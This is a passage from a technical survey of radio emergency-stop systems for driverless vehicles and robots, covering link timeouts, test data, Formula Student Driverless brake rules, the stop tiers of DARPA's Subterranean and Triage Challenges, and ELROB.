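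Teams are tempted to lengthen the timeout because false stops annoy operators every day, while a long timeout does harm only in an emergency. The equipment often makes this easy. Users can set the timeout on Torc's stop, and its transmitter has a bypass mode that they enter with a sequence of button presses. The mode presumably lets a vehicle run without the link, which would help someone move a vehicle whose transmitter has broken but would remove the protection if they forgot to turn the mode off.

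By default, Conductix's transmitter turns its radio off if nobody presses a function button for 15 minutes. Someone supervising a driverless vehicle may have nothing to press for hours, so they would have good reason to make the period unlimited, which the manual allows. The transmitter should then not be left unattended, because it would keep sending the receiver the signal that all is well.

A short timeout is less disruptive when the link is quick to restore. With Cattron's system, a worker who walks out of range and returns within 30 seconds can restore the link by pressing a button on the handset. Someone still has to reset the machine separately, so a returning signal cannot start it. Making the reset too convenient is risky. *Field Notes* recommends a script that clears the robot's watchdog lock, but a researcher could run such a script from a laptop without looking at the robot.

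### What recent tests measured

*Athena* (a 2025 conference paper) reports one of the more thorough published tests of a low-cost radio stop. The stop switched the robot's power off and on 1,000 times in each of five set-ups. The average delay was 8 milliseconds at 12 metres in the open, at 12 metres through a glass door, and at 3 metres past a pillar. It was 33 milliseconds through a building wall, and 249 milliseconds when the robot used only LoRa, a long-range system and the slowest of its three radio connections. The longest delay in any trial was 268 milliseconds.

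The test timed how long power took to come back on, because the measuring circuit drained too slowly to time the cut. This is a fair measure of the radio delay, since "stop" and "go" messages take the same time to send. But it leaves out the 300-millisecond timeout, so the figures don't cover a lost link.

The delays also slow the robot's response to a lost link. If LoRa is the only working connection and the transmitter dies, its last message takes roughly a quarter of a second to arrive, and the robot then waits another 300 milliseconds. In that time, Athena would move about 0.8 metres at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, and a desert racer with the same link would move nearly 10 metres. Starting the timer when the vehicle sends a request, instead of when a reply arrives, would remove the message delay.

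*Athena* describes the stop as reliable throughout the experiments. If one set-up had 1,000 trials and all of them succeeded, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.3%. That is good evidence for a laboratory, but an outdoor vehicle would also face rain, vibration and interference from other radios.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested lost links by breaking the connection to a walking robot in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection and stopping the safety controller. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. The variety of faults is the best part of the test, because a failure anywhere along the chain has to stop the signal from reaching the robot.

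However, twelve trials are few, since a robot that failed to stop one time in ten would still pass all twelve more than a quarter of the time. The study also did not measure the rate of false stops or how much packet loss the watchdog could tolerate, leaving both for later work, so it is unclear whether the timeout it used would be acceptable in daily operation.

*A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) proposes a wider set of tests for a small rover, including old commands, a lost receiver, low voltage and a controller that resets itself. The tester records the time taken to detect each fault and how the rover moves as it stops. The paper's stopping distance of 43 centimetres from 0.4 m/s is calculated, allowing 0.3 seconds for delay and 15 centimetres of margin. Measuring the distance under each fault would be more useful, since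 low voltage could both slow detection and weaken the brakes.

### Faults that a fail-safe link cannot catch

A two-way link with a timeout turns many failures into stops, but it has no effect on others.

| Fault | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|
| Flat battery, broken transmitter, lost or jammed signal | stops after the timeout |
| Another transmitter on the same frequency | ignores its messages, and stops if its own transmitter is silent |
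| Old messages from a queue | rejects them and stops after the timeout |
| Stop button's contacts stuck in the transmitter | keeps going |
| Transmitter linked to a different machine | keeps going |
| Receiver output stuck in the run state | keeps going |
| Operator looking elsewhere | keeps going |

A stuck output is the hardest failure to notice. A welded contact or a frozen program can leave the output on, as with the Overbot's main relay or N.A.G.L.F.A.R.E.'s microcontroller. The vehicle then still receives permission to drive, even if the radio link works and the receiver recognises a stop command.

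Wiring two outputs so that either can stop the vehicle reduces this risk, but it can also hide a fault, because if one output sticks, the other still stops the vehicle when someone tests the button. If the second output then sticks too, the radio stop no longer works. Conductix's receiver uses relays whose contacts move together, so a welded contact holds a monitoring contact out of place, which a circuit can detect. The company also requires a function test at least every month for its most demanding safety grade and every year for the grade below. A competition team can test far more often, but it should test each output separately, and do so by switching off the transmitter as well as by pressing the button.

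A machine with a radio stop may also be able to run before any handset is linked. Cattron's receiver has two sets of relays. Its stop relays stay closed when no handset is linked, so a factory can run the machine with its wired buttons alone. Its communication-loss relays close only when at least one handset is linked and none has lost contact. If the installer leaves these out of the circuit, the machine can run with nobody holding a radio stop. A driverless vehicle's circuit should include them, so that the vehicle cannot move until someone has linked a handset.

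Even then, the relays do not react if a second person forgets to link their handset. Cattron also warns that a handset may link to a neighbouring machine, leaving its holder without the protection they expect. Pressing the button once before the vehicle moves, and checking that the right vehicle responds, would reveal either mistake.

In the manual for another of its products, Cattron states that the radio stop supplements the wired emergency stop on the equipment and does not replace it. The manual gives no reason, but a wired switch that bypasses the receiver would still work if the handset's button stuck, the operator linked the handset to the wrong machine, or the receiver's output failed.

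### Virginia Tech's three-switch system

A receiver can only open or close contacts, and the vehicle's response depends on how they are wired to it. Earlier safety systems often suited only one kind of vehicle, so Avitabile designed an add-on for land vehicles, boats and aircraft in his master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *Development of a Multi-Level Emergency Stop System for Unmanned Vehicles* (2006). Three switches on a hand-held transmitter engage and disengage contacts in the vehicle's receiver, and the user decides what each contact does.

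On a desert racer, one switch might pause the vehicle, a second might idle the engine and apply the brakes, and a third might cut the fuel and ignition. On an aircraft, cutting the engine could be the most dangerous response, so the same switch might start a controlled descent instead. A design with a fixed response would have to use the same one on every vehicle.

The flexibility also makes the installer responsible for wiring the stop safely. If closing a contact triggers the stop, the switch works in a test with everything connected but does nothing once a wire breaks. The fail-safe choice is to let the vehicle drive only while the contact is closed. The user also has to decide which of the three responses a lost link should trigger.

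### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA faced the same variety in its Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. At the trials in December 2013, one task was to drive a Polaris Ranger, a petrol vehicle from the same family as the Overbot, round a 250-foot course. RoboticsTomorrow's *DRC SafeStop Case Study*, a promotional piece, reports that Polaris fitted each vehicle with Torc's radio stop. Other robots had an emergency stop through their tethers, according to the case study, but NASA's Valkyrie ran on a battery without a tether, so it carried a Torc stop on its back.

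By the finals in June 2015, the robots no longer used tethers. Motherboard reported that all 23 teams had to operate their robots wirelessly and that DARPA deliberately degraded the links between robots and operators to imitate a disaster such as Fukushima. A stop that shared those links would probably have halted robots repeatedly, so it made sense to put the stop on a separate radio.

MRO Magazine's *Humanistic Robotics Teams up with DARPA to Elevate Safety* (2015) reprints a press release that the maker of that radio stop issued a few days before the event. The company said that all 25 finalists had to fit its device, while Motherboard reported that 23 competed. The company also said that the device kept up constant two-way communication, closely monitored the link at the machine's end and sent its stop signal through two outputs.

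These features are sensible for the reasons given above, but the evidence for how well they worked comes from the seller. The company claimed that its link was "always available to stop the machine". No radio link can be guaranteed to be always available, though a good design can ensure that the machine stops when the link is unavailable. The release also quotes Daniel Lee, a University of Pennsylvania engineer whose laboratory had been the company's first customer for its wireless product. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Requires Robotics Finalists to Use Humanistic Robotics’ Wireless Stop Tool* repeats the company's announcement, so it adds no independent support. Motherboard's independent report confirms that the robots ran without tethers over poor links, but it does not describe the stop. None of these accounts mentions anyone using the device to halt a robot at the finals.

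AutonomouStuff's *Wireless Emergency Stop* (2019), which covers a later stop with the same SafetySense technology, lists a delay of less than 300 milliseconds, a range of 1,000 feet and 12 hours of battery life. It also describes the product as "designed to meet" performance level d, Category 3, of ISO 13849, a standard for the safety parts of control systems. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and Category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the stop. "Designed to meet" is the seller's own assessment, whereas Cattron's *Wireless Emergency Stops* lists certification by TÜV Nord, an outside testing body, to a level that allows less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

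Neither rating covers what the robot does when the stop signal arrives. According to the press release, DARPA deliberately let teams use the device on its own or build it into their robots' systems. A walking robot that loses all power may fall over, possibly onto someone, so one wiring scheme would not have suited every entrant. But the rule ensured only that each team had a radio stop, and let the team decide what the stop did. For its first desert race, DARPA had lent teams stop receivers, specified what each of the two outputs must do, and made every team demonstrate both.

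## Formula Student Driverless and its remote emergency system

In Formula Student, university teams design and build small formula-style racing cars. Every car that drives itself must carry the same model of radio stop, which must trigger a dedicated emergency brake. Inspectors test the brake from a speed of at least 40 km/h (25 mph). These rules give teams much less freedom than DARPA gave the finalists in its 2015 robot contest, who could decide what their radio stops did.

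Formula Student Germany's *Event Handbook 2026* (2026) scheduled the German event for 11 to 16 August at Hockenheim, with places for 84 electric cars. Up to 42 of the teams could also enter the Driverless Cup. The same car must run with a student driving in some disciplines and with an empty cockpit in others. In driverless mode it steers between blue cones on its left and yellow cones on its right, on a track that may be only three metres wide. One discipline is a 75-metre sprint. A car that covered this distance in five seconds at constant acceleration would finish at 30 m/s (67 mph).

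Formula Student Germany's *Formula Student Rules 2026* set out the stop system in detail. A later version, 1.1, only clarified existing rules, according to Formula Student Germany's *FS Rules 2026 v1.1 published*.

### One model of radio for every team

The organisers call the radio stop the Remote Emergency System. Each team buys the model named in Formula Student Germany's *Driverless Specification 2026* (2026), a Gross-Funk transmitter and receiver. The unit is certified to the third of four safety levels in the standard EN 61508. Cattron's certified radio stops meet the same limit on dangerous failures.

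The transmitter has a stop button and a "Go" button, which starts the chosen run. Once the car has crossed the starting line, the team may receive data from it but may send it radio signals only through this transmitter, so they cannot steer it from a laptop if it gets into trouble.

Officials may give a team an electronic key for the length of a run. It replaces the team's own key and moves the transmitter to a separate set of race frequencies, presumably to prevent interference between teams' radios. The team must also turn a switch on the car so that the receiver uses the same set. If someone forgets the switch, the receiver should receive no signal and the car should not be able to drive.

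### A relay in the shutdown circuit

Every car has a shutdown circuit, which carries current only while all of its switches are closed. If any switch opens, an electric car's battery disconnects from its motors, or a petrol car loses its fuel supply and ignition. The radio receiver has a relay in this circuit, in series with the car's shutdown buttons. The relay opens when someone presses the remote's stop button, when the radio signal is lost, or when the receiver loses power, and the driving software cannot hold it closed.

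A human driver does not need the radio stop, so the rules require a second relay that bypasses the receiver during manual driving. This creates a new hazard, because if the bypass stayed closed during a driverless run, current would flow around the receiver's relay when it opened on command, and the car would keep moving.

The rules deal with this by requiring a bypass relay with two contacts, mechanically linked so that both cannot be closed at once. One contact forms the bypass. The other sits in the electrical supply to the emergency brake, which needs power to stay released. If the bypass contact welds closed, the second contact cannot close, so the brake gets no power and the car cannot set off by itself.

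### A brake that needs power to stay off

A button or radio can only signal a vehicle to stop. On the Overbot, both triggered the same motor-driven brake, which did not work without a working battery, and N.A.G.L.F.A.R.E. had no brake. Formula Student includes the brake in the stop system.

The emergency brake must store its energy mechanically, for example in compressed air or a spring, and must apply itself when its electrical supply fails. That supply passes through a relay that the shutdown circuit holds closed. When the circuit opens, the relay opens too, and the stored energy applies the brakes. The relays that disconnect an electric car's battery may open after a short delay, but the brake's relay must open without delay. The rules do not count the drive motors as a brake, presumably because they could not slow the car after a loss of power.

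*Autonomous System Beginners Guide 2022/23* (Stollberger, Gebhardt et al., 2023), the organisers' guide to an earlier edition of the rules, describes two ways a team can build such a brake. In the first, a tank of compressed air feeds a cylinder through a valve that opens when it loses power. In the second, springs push on the brakes all the time and air or hydraulic pressure holds the springs back, as in the parking brake of a heavy lorry.

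Springs and a pressurized air tank can both apply the brakes when the electricity fails, but they respond differently to a leak. With springs, a loss of pressure puts the brakes on, whereas a leaking tank loses the energy the brake needs without any immediate sign. A team that chooses a tank therefore has to measure its pressure continuously. The tank makes manual driving simpler, though, because a person can vent the air and leave the pedal free, while springs have to be detached.

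### A second brake and something to watch both

A single stored-energy brake can still fail if its valve sticks or its tank bursts. If one more fault could leave a car with no brakes, the rules require it to stop itself and open its shutdown circuit while it still has a working brake. In practice, a car therefore needs two brakes.

The guide's worked example uses two air tanks, two valves and two "fluidic muscles", tubes that shorten when air fills them and pull on the brake pedal. Each tank holds enough air for one emergency stop. Both fill from one source, such as a paintball gun bottle, but one-way valves keep air from escaping from the intact tank if the other bursts. The second brake may instead be an electric actuator that the car also uses for ordinary braking, because the first brake can still stop the car if the electricity fails.

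When both muscles pull on the same pedal, they both depend on it. Stollberger and colleagues recommend a generous strength margin for the connection to it, and slots that keep a jammed muscle from blocking the other one or the driver's foot. A team can avoid using the pedal by giving the emergency brake its own hydraulic cylinders, but every method of braking still uses the same discs, pads and tyres.

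A small computer called the supervisor monitors the pressures and sensors and opens the shutdown circuit if it finds a fault. The supervisor can freeze, so the example adds a separate watchdog, like the Overbot's, that opens the shutdown circuit if the supervisor's signal doesn't change for 100 milliseconds. The guide advises against wiring the watchdog's output straight to the supervisor, because a broken supervisor could then force that wire into the healthy state.

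Before each run, the supervisor tests these parts in order:

1. It stops its signal on purpose and checks that the watchdog notices.
2. It checks that the tanks are full and that pressure builds up in the brake lines.
3. Once the drive system is on, it switches off the first brake and checks that the second still holds pressure, then repeats the test the other way round.

The last step detects a fault that testing both brakes together would miss, as with paired outputs on a radio receiver. The Overbot's emergency braking path had no such automatic check.

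A team has one minute after lining up to get its car ready, and may lose its place in the queue if it takes longer. This favours bottled air over an on-board compressor, which would have to fill the tanks quickly.

### How much software the stop depends on

Earlier rules required part of this system to use non-programmable logic (fixed circuits that run no program) to hold the shutdown circuit open after a stop. The organisers removed the requirement in 2023, and Stollberger and colleagues explain that the rules for switching on the drive system already provide this latching. The 2026 chapter on the brake does not restore the requirement. A program may now decide whether the brake is fit for use and whether the shutdown circuit may close.

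The software's position in the circuit matters more than its presence. In the guide's example, the supervisor controls each brake through an electronic switch that comes after the relays in the supply line. The supervisor can apply the brake by cutting the power, but it cannot send power around an open relay. If it freezes or malfunctions, it therefore cannot keep the brake released once the radio relay has opened. N.A.G.L.F.A.R.E.'s radio stop lacked this protection.

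A programming mistake could still let a car start with a bad brake. If the supervisor accepted an empty tank as full, the car would pass its own checks and drive off. Pressing the radio stop would then cut the drive power, but the tank would have nothing to release, so the second brake, if healthy, would have to stop the car. An inspector who tests the brake on the day would not find this mistake if the tank was full.

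### What the inspectors test

Inspectors trigger the emergency brake several times during an initial static inspection. The guide tells teams to make every safety-related signal accessible through its own connector or a breakout box, so that inspectors can interrupt or falsify it and see how the car reacts. This testing goes well beyond IGVC's qualification.

Next comes the brake test, which a human driver must pass first by locking all four wheels and stopping in a straight line. In an electric car, the driver must switch off the drive with the cockpit shutdown button before braking, so that only the mechanical brakes slow the car. The car attempts the driverless test only after passing this one. It must accelerate by itself to at least 40 km/h within 20 metres, on a straight between cones, and then someone triggers the radio stop.

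The rules set two limits that together determine the permitted stopping distance. The brakes must begin to slow the car within 200 milliseconds of the shutdown circuit opening, and the average deceleration on a dry track must exceed 10 m/s², slightly more than the acceleration of gravity. At these limits, a car travelling at 40 km/h covers 2.2 metres before it begins to slow and another 6.2 metres while braking, 8.4 metres in all. A car with the same delay that took 10 metres to stop would be braking at only 7.9 m/s² and would fail. On a wet track, officials lengthen the distance according to the grip.

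The same sum shows how far a car would travel in less favourable cases, starting from 40 km/h.

| Case | Delay | Deceleration | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the test | 0.2 s | 10 m/s² | 8.4 m |
| One fault in the brake system | 0.2 s | 5 m/s² | 14.6 m |
| A person has to notice the problem first | 1.5 s | 10 m/s² | 22.8 m |

The second case uses half the normal deceleration, which the rules recommend after a single fault but do not require. The third uses the same human delay as the earlier examples. It shows a limit of the official test, which starts measuring when the radio stop triggers and so leaves out the time a person needs to notice a problem.

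Stollberger and colleagues therefore urge teams to let the car trigger the brake itself when it detects a serious fault, such as the loss of its cameras. The organisers also tell teams that this may save their car from a crash. At 40 km/h, braking automatically would stop the car about 14 metres sooner. A car that follows the wrong cones without detecting a fault still needs the person with the transmitter to stop it.

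The test has other gaps. A car crossing the sprint's finish line at 30 m/s carries about seven times the energy of one at 40 km/h. It would need 51 metres to stop if the brake only just met the limits, and 90 metres with a person's reaction time added, but the stopping area is 75 metres long. The test is also run in a straight line, while most of the driving disciplines are mostly bends, where the tyres already use some of their grip to turn. The rules require the car to stay stable during an emergency stop and allow it to steer until it halts, but the dynamic test does not check its stability in a corner.

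| Part | What it protects against | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Radio relay in the shutdown circuit | faulty driving software, lost signal | radio stop at 40 km/h or more |
| Stored-energy brake | loss of electrical power | repeated firing in the static inspection, then the driving test |
| Second brake | stuck valve, burst tank | the car tests each brake alone before every run |
| Supervisor | leaks, broken wires, bad sensors | inspectors interfere with its signals |
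| Watchdog | frozen supervisor | the supervisor stops its signal before every run |

### When the signal drops out

The radio stop is fail-safe, so a weak signal can trigger an emergency stop. When signal strength falls below a threshold, the receiver opens the shutdown circuit and the car brakes as hard as if someone had pressed the button. The receiver warns the car's computers 200 milliseconds before it opens the circuit. A car could use the warning to begin slowing gently, although the rules do not require it. At 40 km/h the car travels 2.2 metres between the warning and the relay opening, and may travel another 2.2 metres before the brake responds.

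The advice to teams is mostly about the antenna. It should be clear of metal and other antennas, and the team should test its range with the car pointing in every direction, because each side of the car faces the transmitter at some point in a lap. The guide warns that distances and obstacles at the competition may differ from those at the team's test site. A radio that works well there may therefore stop the car partway round the track at Hockenheim.

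A false stop normally ends the team's run, because the emergency brake stays on until someone releases it at the car. Officials may grant a re-run if the team can prove that it did not cause the signal loss. The team must upload the recording from a data logger that the organisers supply, then report the problem before the discipline closes. The receiver outputs the state of its stop button and the quality of the radio signal, so the recording can show whether the signal faded or someone pressed the button.

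Officials may also grant a re-run when someone uses the radio stop to keep the track safe. A student from the team with a special qualification, the Autonomous System Responsible (ASR), holds the transmitter at race control. Unlike the judges at IGVC and DARPA's races, an ASR who presses early may be giving up a good run. The possibility of a re-run makes that decision easier, but the ASR still has some reason to hesitate because officials decide whether to grant one.

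### The buttons on the car and who can reach them

The car has its own shutdown buttons, including one in the cockpit. Pressing any of them opens the same circuit that the radio stop opens and applies the same brake. During a driverless run, the cockpit must be empty, and the guide forbids anyone to approach a car in its driving state, so the radio is the only stop a person can use while the car is moving.

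The on-board buttons still matter at the start and the finish. A car waiting on the line has its drive system on and its brakes applied, and only the ASR and officials may stand near it. If it did something unexpected, any of them could press a button without the transmitter. The rules also give them time to leave. The car must ignore the "Go" button for the first five seconds after it becomes ready, and once it accepts the command it must wait another three before moving. At an ordinary walking pace, a person can get about 11 metres away in those eight seconds.

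Coloured lights on the car show which state it is in. Steady yellow means ready, and flashing yellow means driving or about to drive. Steady blue means the car has finished its run, and flashing blue means it has made an emergency stop, which also sounds an alarm for eight to ten seconds. The emergency brake is on in both blue states. DARPA's rules on lights and horns did not distinguish between a paused vehicle and a disabled one.

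Unlike a vehicle in DARPA's pause mode, the car cannot drive away until someone standing next to it releases the emergency brake. No radio command can do this, so the person has to operate two red handles on the car, marked "Brake release". The ASR may fetch the car only after an official agrees, and is also responsible for locking the power switch for the steering and brake actuators in the off position whenever the car leaves the driving area.

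On a car with air tanks, the handles may vent the air that the brake depends on, so the rules require protection against accidental operation, such as when the car hits a cone. A stationary car held by air pressure could also start to roll if the air slowly leaked out. Springs would keep holding it, which is a good reason to prefer them on a slope.

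## The three stop levels of the DARPA Subterranean and Triage Challenges

Formula Student can let a car brake whenever its radio signal fades, because someone can walk out to the track and release it. But in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, robots were often out of radio contact as they drove, walked and flew through mines and underground structures, and their teams could not go in after them.

The Department of War lists the Subterranean Challenge's events from August 2019 to September 2021, with one competition for physical robots and another in simulation. In the physical competition, each team sent in a group of robots to find objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and heated manikins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point for each report that named an object correctly and gave its location to within 5 metres. One human supervisor communicated with the robots from a base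 station near the entrance.

DARPA's Triage Challenge, which began in 2023 and has its final planned for November 2026, puts robots among people. Drones and ground robots search a simulated disaster for casualties, played by actors and manikins, and assess their injuries from a distance. A ground robot may weigh up to 200 kg and travel at up to 5 m/s (11 mph), but must stay at least 2 metres from every casualty.

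Both contests use the same three levels of emergency stop, which DARPA calls tiers.

| Stop | Who triggers it | Main use | Time allowed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team radio stop (Tier 1) | the team | a robot that misbehaves within radio contact | 30 seconds, or 60 for all the team's robots |
| Recovery stop (Tier 2) | DARPA staff | making robots safe to approach | 30 seconds |
| On-board button (Tier 3) | anyone beside the robot | a robot that people are about to handle | 5 seconds (Triage Challenge) |

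DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2025) for the Triage Challenge, which date from January 2026 despite the year on the cover, describe the team radio stop and the button most fully. The human supervisor, an operator or a safety officer may trigger the team radio stop. If the safety officer does, the human supervisor must authorise and carry out the reset, so the stop and reset normally involve two people.

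Every platform heavier than 10 kg needs a red mushroom-shaped button that latches when pressed and releases with a twist. Recovery staff must be able to reach it easily. Drones can weigh at most 9 kg, so only ground robots need one.

### A transmitter that stays silent

In the Subterranean Challenge, every mobile platform over half a kilogram carried a DARPA-specified radio receiver for the recovery stop. The receiver weighed 9 grams and also served as an identity tag. Gates along the course detected passing robots by radar and queried each receiver to identify its robot.

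The receivers use radio frequencies around 900 MHz and form a mesh network, in which each receiver can repeat a stop command it receives. Suppose a tunnel runs straight for 100 metres and then bends. Rock blocks the signal from a recovery worker at the mouth to a robot round the bend, but a robot at the bend can pass the command on. The gates also repeat it at full power.

Each step in the relay probably needs a clear line of sight, according to DARPA's *Questions and Answers* (2021), which collects its replies to competitors. Each receiver also draws its power from its robot. If the robot at the bend has a flat battery, it can't relay the command, and the robot hidden beyond it may not receive the command until the worker reaches the bend.

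According to DARPA's guide to the receiver, the hand-held transmitters send nothing until someone triggers a stop, to avoid interfering with the teams' own radios. Once triggered, they repeat the stop command 5 to 30 times a second. Because the transmitters send no keepalive signal, a robot cannot distinguish a quiet channel from a broken receiver.

The receiver's connection to the robot has the same weakness. A high voltage on one pin stops the robot, and a low voltage lets it continue. A receiver without power cannot produce the high voltage, so the robot keeps going, whereas a Formula Student car would brake.

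Once triggered, the pin stays high even after the transmitter stops sending. It returns to low only when the receiver restarts or gets a reset command from the robot's computer. A brief power cut after a stop could therefore allow the robot to move again. If the transmitter is still on and within range, the next stop command arrives within a fifth of a second, so recovery staff have good reason to leave the transmitter on while they work.

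The reset command is harder to guard against because it lets the robot's own software cancel the stop. A robot could then restart without the staff knowing, so DARPA forbade teams to use the command during official runs without permission, but the receiver does not enforce that rule.

### What thirty seconds allows

The robot must halt within 30 seconds after its receiver gets the command. DARPA does not explain the figure, but its guide says that a robot must detect the signal much sooner than that to leave time for a safe stop. The limit is probably this long because it applies to every type of robot and has to suit the slowest. A drone has to land, for example, and a walking robot may have to lower itself.

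A 30-second limit is fast enough for recovery because the run is over, so staff can transmit the command, wait half a minute and walk in. A robot moving at 1 m/s could cover 30 metres in that time, so staff need to be at least that far from it when it first receives the command. They may also have to wait again at each corner, where a robot could be receiving the command for the first time. A robot that came round a bend 10 metres away at 1 m/s could reach them in ten seconds, still within the limit.

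The same limit is far too long to prevent a collision, as the Triage Challenge's figures for speed and distance show.

| Robot's speed | Distance it may cover in 30 seconds | Time to cross the 2-metre gap to a casualty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 30 m | 2 s |
| 5 m/s (maximum) | 150 m | 0.4 s |

A robot that took the full 30 seconds to stop would be certain to stop within 2 metres only if it was moving at less than 7 centimetres a second. The radio accounts for almost none of this time, since the command repeats at least five times a second. Most wheeled robots could stop much faster than the rule requires, but staff cannot count on that with an unfamiliar machine.

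At full speed, even an instant response would be too late, because a robot travelling at 5 m/s needs 2.5 metres to stop at the braking rate of 5 m/s² assumed earlier.

### Robots that drive out of radio range

Most radio stops are safer if they also halt the robot when the link is lost, but underground this could end the mission within minutes. The robot might stop at the first bend, where no radio command could reach it and no team member could go in to restart it. If it kept going without contact, it could explore, drive back into range and report what it had found.

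DARPA warned teams that the courses would seriously impede radio communication, and it accepted that a robot out of contact might send no new map information for a while. When one competitor asked how long a robot could run without contact before DARPA ended the run, DARPA replied that it did not expect to end a run solely because of lost communication.

Another competitor planned to let its robots continue exploring if the link to the operator failed. It asked DARPA whether the stop had to work from the operator's console, which would have ruled this out, or whether a hand-held unit for DARPA's staff would be enough. DARPA answered that the team radio stop had to work wherever the team's own communications reached, and that a portable stop would help staff recover robots beyond that range. Each team had to supply at least one portable stop, and DARPA could ask for more from teams with many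 robots.

A robot could therefore spend much of a run where its team could not stop it. The main justification is that few people could be in its way. Only DARPA's staff could enter the course, and DARPA said that any staff there during a run should not be visible to the robots. A barrier would protect them from a robot that avoided obstacles properly. If a robot out of contact with its team broke through, only the recovery stop or the robot's on-board button could stop it.

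Teams could not narrow this gap by adding a keepalive to DARPA's receiver. When one team asked to use the receiver for heartbeats or simple commands, DARPA refused, citing safety and fairness. In its answers, DARPA left teams to decide whether a robot should limit the risk by itself, for example by turning back towards its last point of contact after a set time.

### Testing, exceptions and getting the robots out

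To qualify for an event, a team had to show on video that a robot of each type responded to the recovery stop. The team could do this without a radio by showing where the receiver would go, measuring the power supply with a meter and setting the stop pin high by some other means. Testing without a radio showed whether the robot responded to the pin, but not whether a radio command would reach the robot. At the events, teams had to demonstrate the stop on every robot, and DARPA checked the stops again before runs at the final.

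Testing at home was harder, because DARPA supplied receivers without a transmitter. When one team offered $350 for a transmitter, DARPA told it to build its own from published designs or to connect a matching radio to a computer. Another team needed a wireless stop because its institution required one for work in mines. DARPA suggested placing fixed transmitters along the test tunnel to carry the stop command round corners, which would protect people during development as well as recovery.

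DARPA also made an exception for a passive, motorless trolley that one team planned to tow 50 to 100 metres into a tunnel and leave there to extend its radio network. The team had to describe the trolley and its detachment mechanism but did not have to film an emergency stop.

One competitor asked how to clear a stop on a robot that the team's radio could not reach. DARPA said its staff would take the stopped robots out by hand, and that teams could clear the stops once the robots were back in the staging area. In some cases, staff might instead re-enable a robot and have it driven out by remote control.

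Anyone near the robot would then need to use its on-board stop button, because the recovery stop is off and the operator may not see them.

### One team's software stop

*Crawler E-stop* (Ketchum, 2019) describes the stop system on Balto, a robot for the Subterranean Challenge. The team built the system quickly after its original solution could not be delivered in time.

Balto's computer runs a program that receives speed commands from several sources, such as a joystick and the navigation software, and passes on the one with the highest priority. The team radio stop and the recovery stop both send this program a command for zero motion at a higher priority than the others. For the recovery stop, a Teensy microcontroller board, the same kind used on N.A.G.L.F.A.R.E., monitors DARPA's receiver and reports a stop request.

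Commanding zero speed is simple and keeps the robot's computer and sensors running. If the motors actively hold zero speed, it may also keep the robot still on a slope. But the stop works only if the computer can produce the zero command and the programs that handle it next pass it on. If the computer freezes, the outcome depends on what the motor controllers do when commands stop arriving. Golem 2, the truck that ran out of memory in DARPA's 2005 race, kept accelerating on its last command.

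Both radio stops use the same code, so a crash that kept the team from halting Balto would probably keep DARPA from halting it too. Under IGVC's hardware rule, such a design could not be a robot's only radio stop. DARPA required the robot to halt in time, but according to Ketchum it did not require hardware stops at any level.

Ketchum's wiring list puts the on-board button in the control line of a solid-state relay, an electronic switch that carries the robot's main power. Pressing the button turns off the relay without involving the computer. The Teensy has an output in the same line, so it could apparently cut the main power too, but Ketchum does not say when it does. If the recovery stop had used that output, DARPA could have halted Balto even with its computer frozen, as long as the Teensy was working.

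DARPA also required robots to show when the recovery stop had halted them, and Balto does this with a blue light. Such a light partly makes up for the missing keepalive, because staff can see from a distance that the command has arrived. The Teensy controls Balto's light, so the light may show only that the board has received the command. Anyone approaching should also check that the robot has stopped moving.

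### A recovery stop among actors and medics

When the Triage Challenge began, DARPA reused the receiver with the same 30-second limit. In its March 2024 guide, DARPA made the receiver optional for the first workshop and warned that later events might require it. The January 2026 rules require it on every ground robot and leave it optional for drones. DARPA's August 2026 edition, *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), may have changed these details.

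Under the January rules, DARPA can now use the recovery stop during a run as well as at the end. If a robot seems out of control or gets too close to a casualty, officials tell the team to stop it. If the team does not stop it safely, DARPA uses the recovery stop, which halts all of that team's ground robots. Officials can let the unaffected robots restart, but a collision with a casualty ends the run.

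This gives an official a way to stop a robot that its team cannot or will not stop, but the stop may come late. Suppose a robot crosses the 2-metre line heading straight for an actor. With a total delay of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², it stops in time only if it was moving at about 1.2 m/s or slower, an ordinary walking pace. If telling the team takes another second, the limit falls to about 0.8 m/s. Trying the team first and then using the recovery stop adds further delay.

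The casualties' safety therefore depends mainly on the robots keeping their distance, which teams must demonstrate before DARPA lets them compete. A shorter limit on stopping time would still help. Under the rules, ground robots must stop immediately when the team triggers its radio stop, but they are allowed 30 seconds, so a robot that slowed gradually over 20 seconds would comply. The on-board button must stop a robot within 5 seconds. Since drones need not carry the recovery receiver, DARPA could probably apply the same 5-second limit to that receiver without much trouble for wheeled robots.

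The January rules still do not require the team radio stop to work beyond the range of the team's communications, and their emergency-stop section does not say what a ground robot should do when it loses contact. These omissions matter more than they did underground, because actors lie on the course and, in one part of the contest, medics work among the robots. The team's supervisor also cannot see the course during that part. An official who can see the robot and has a transmitter may be the only person able to stop it from a distance.

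In the Triage Challenge, up to two team members may go onto the course after a run to fetch their robots under an official's guidance, whereas only DARPA's staff could do so in the Subterranean Challenge. Team members know where their robot's stop button is and how the robot behaves after a stop, but they may also be more inclined to trust the robot.

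## The European Land Robot Trial and European rules on wireless stop controls

DARPA's underground robots often drove out of range of any radio stop. The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) avoids this by having a person with the transmitter accompany each vehicle along the route. ELROB is an annual competition held in different parts of Europe and run from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. Manufacturers, universities and future users of robots enter scenarios such as convoys, security missions and reconnaissance by day or night. Under ELROB's *Concept & Rules* (2025), a draft for the 2026 event, teams should expect routes of up to several kilometres, with gaps in radio contact and satellite positioning.

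Each vehicle has a crew of two. The operator stays at a control station and cannot see the whole area. The technical assistant accompanies the vehicle and works the radio stop. In the fully autonomous class, the operator may not follow the run on a screen, so only the assistant and the officials are watching.

### One stopped state, two ways into it

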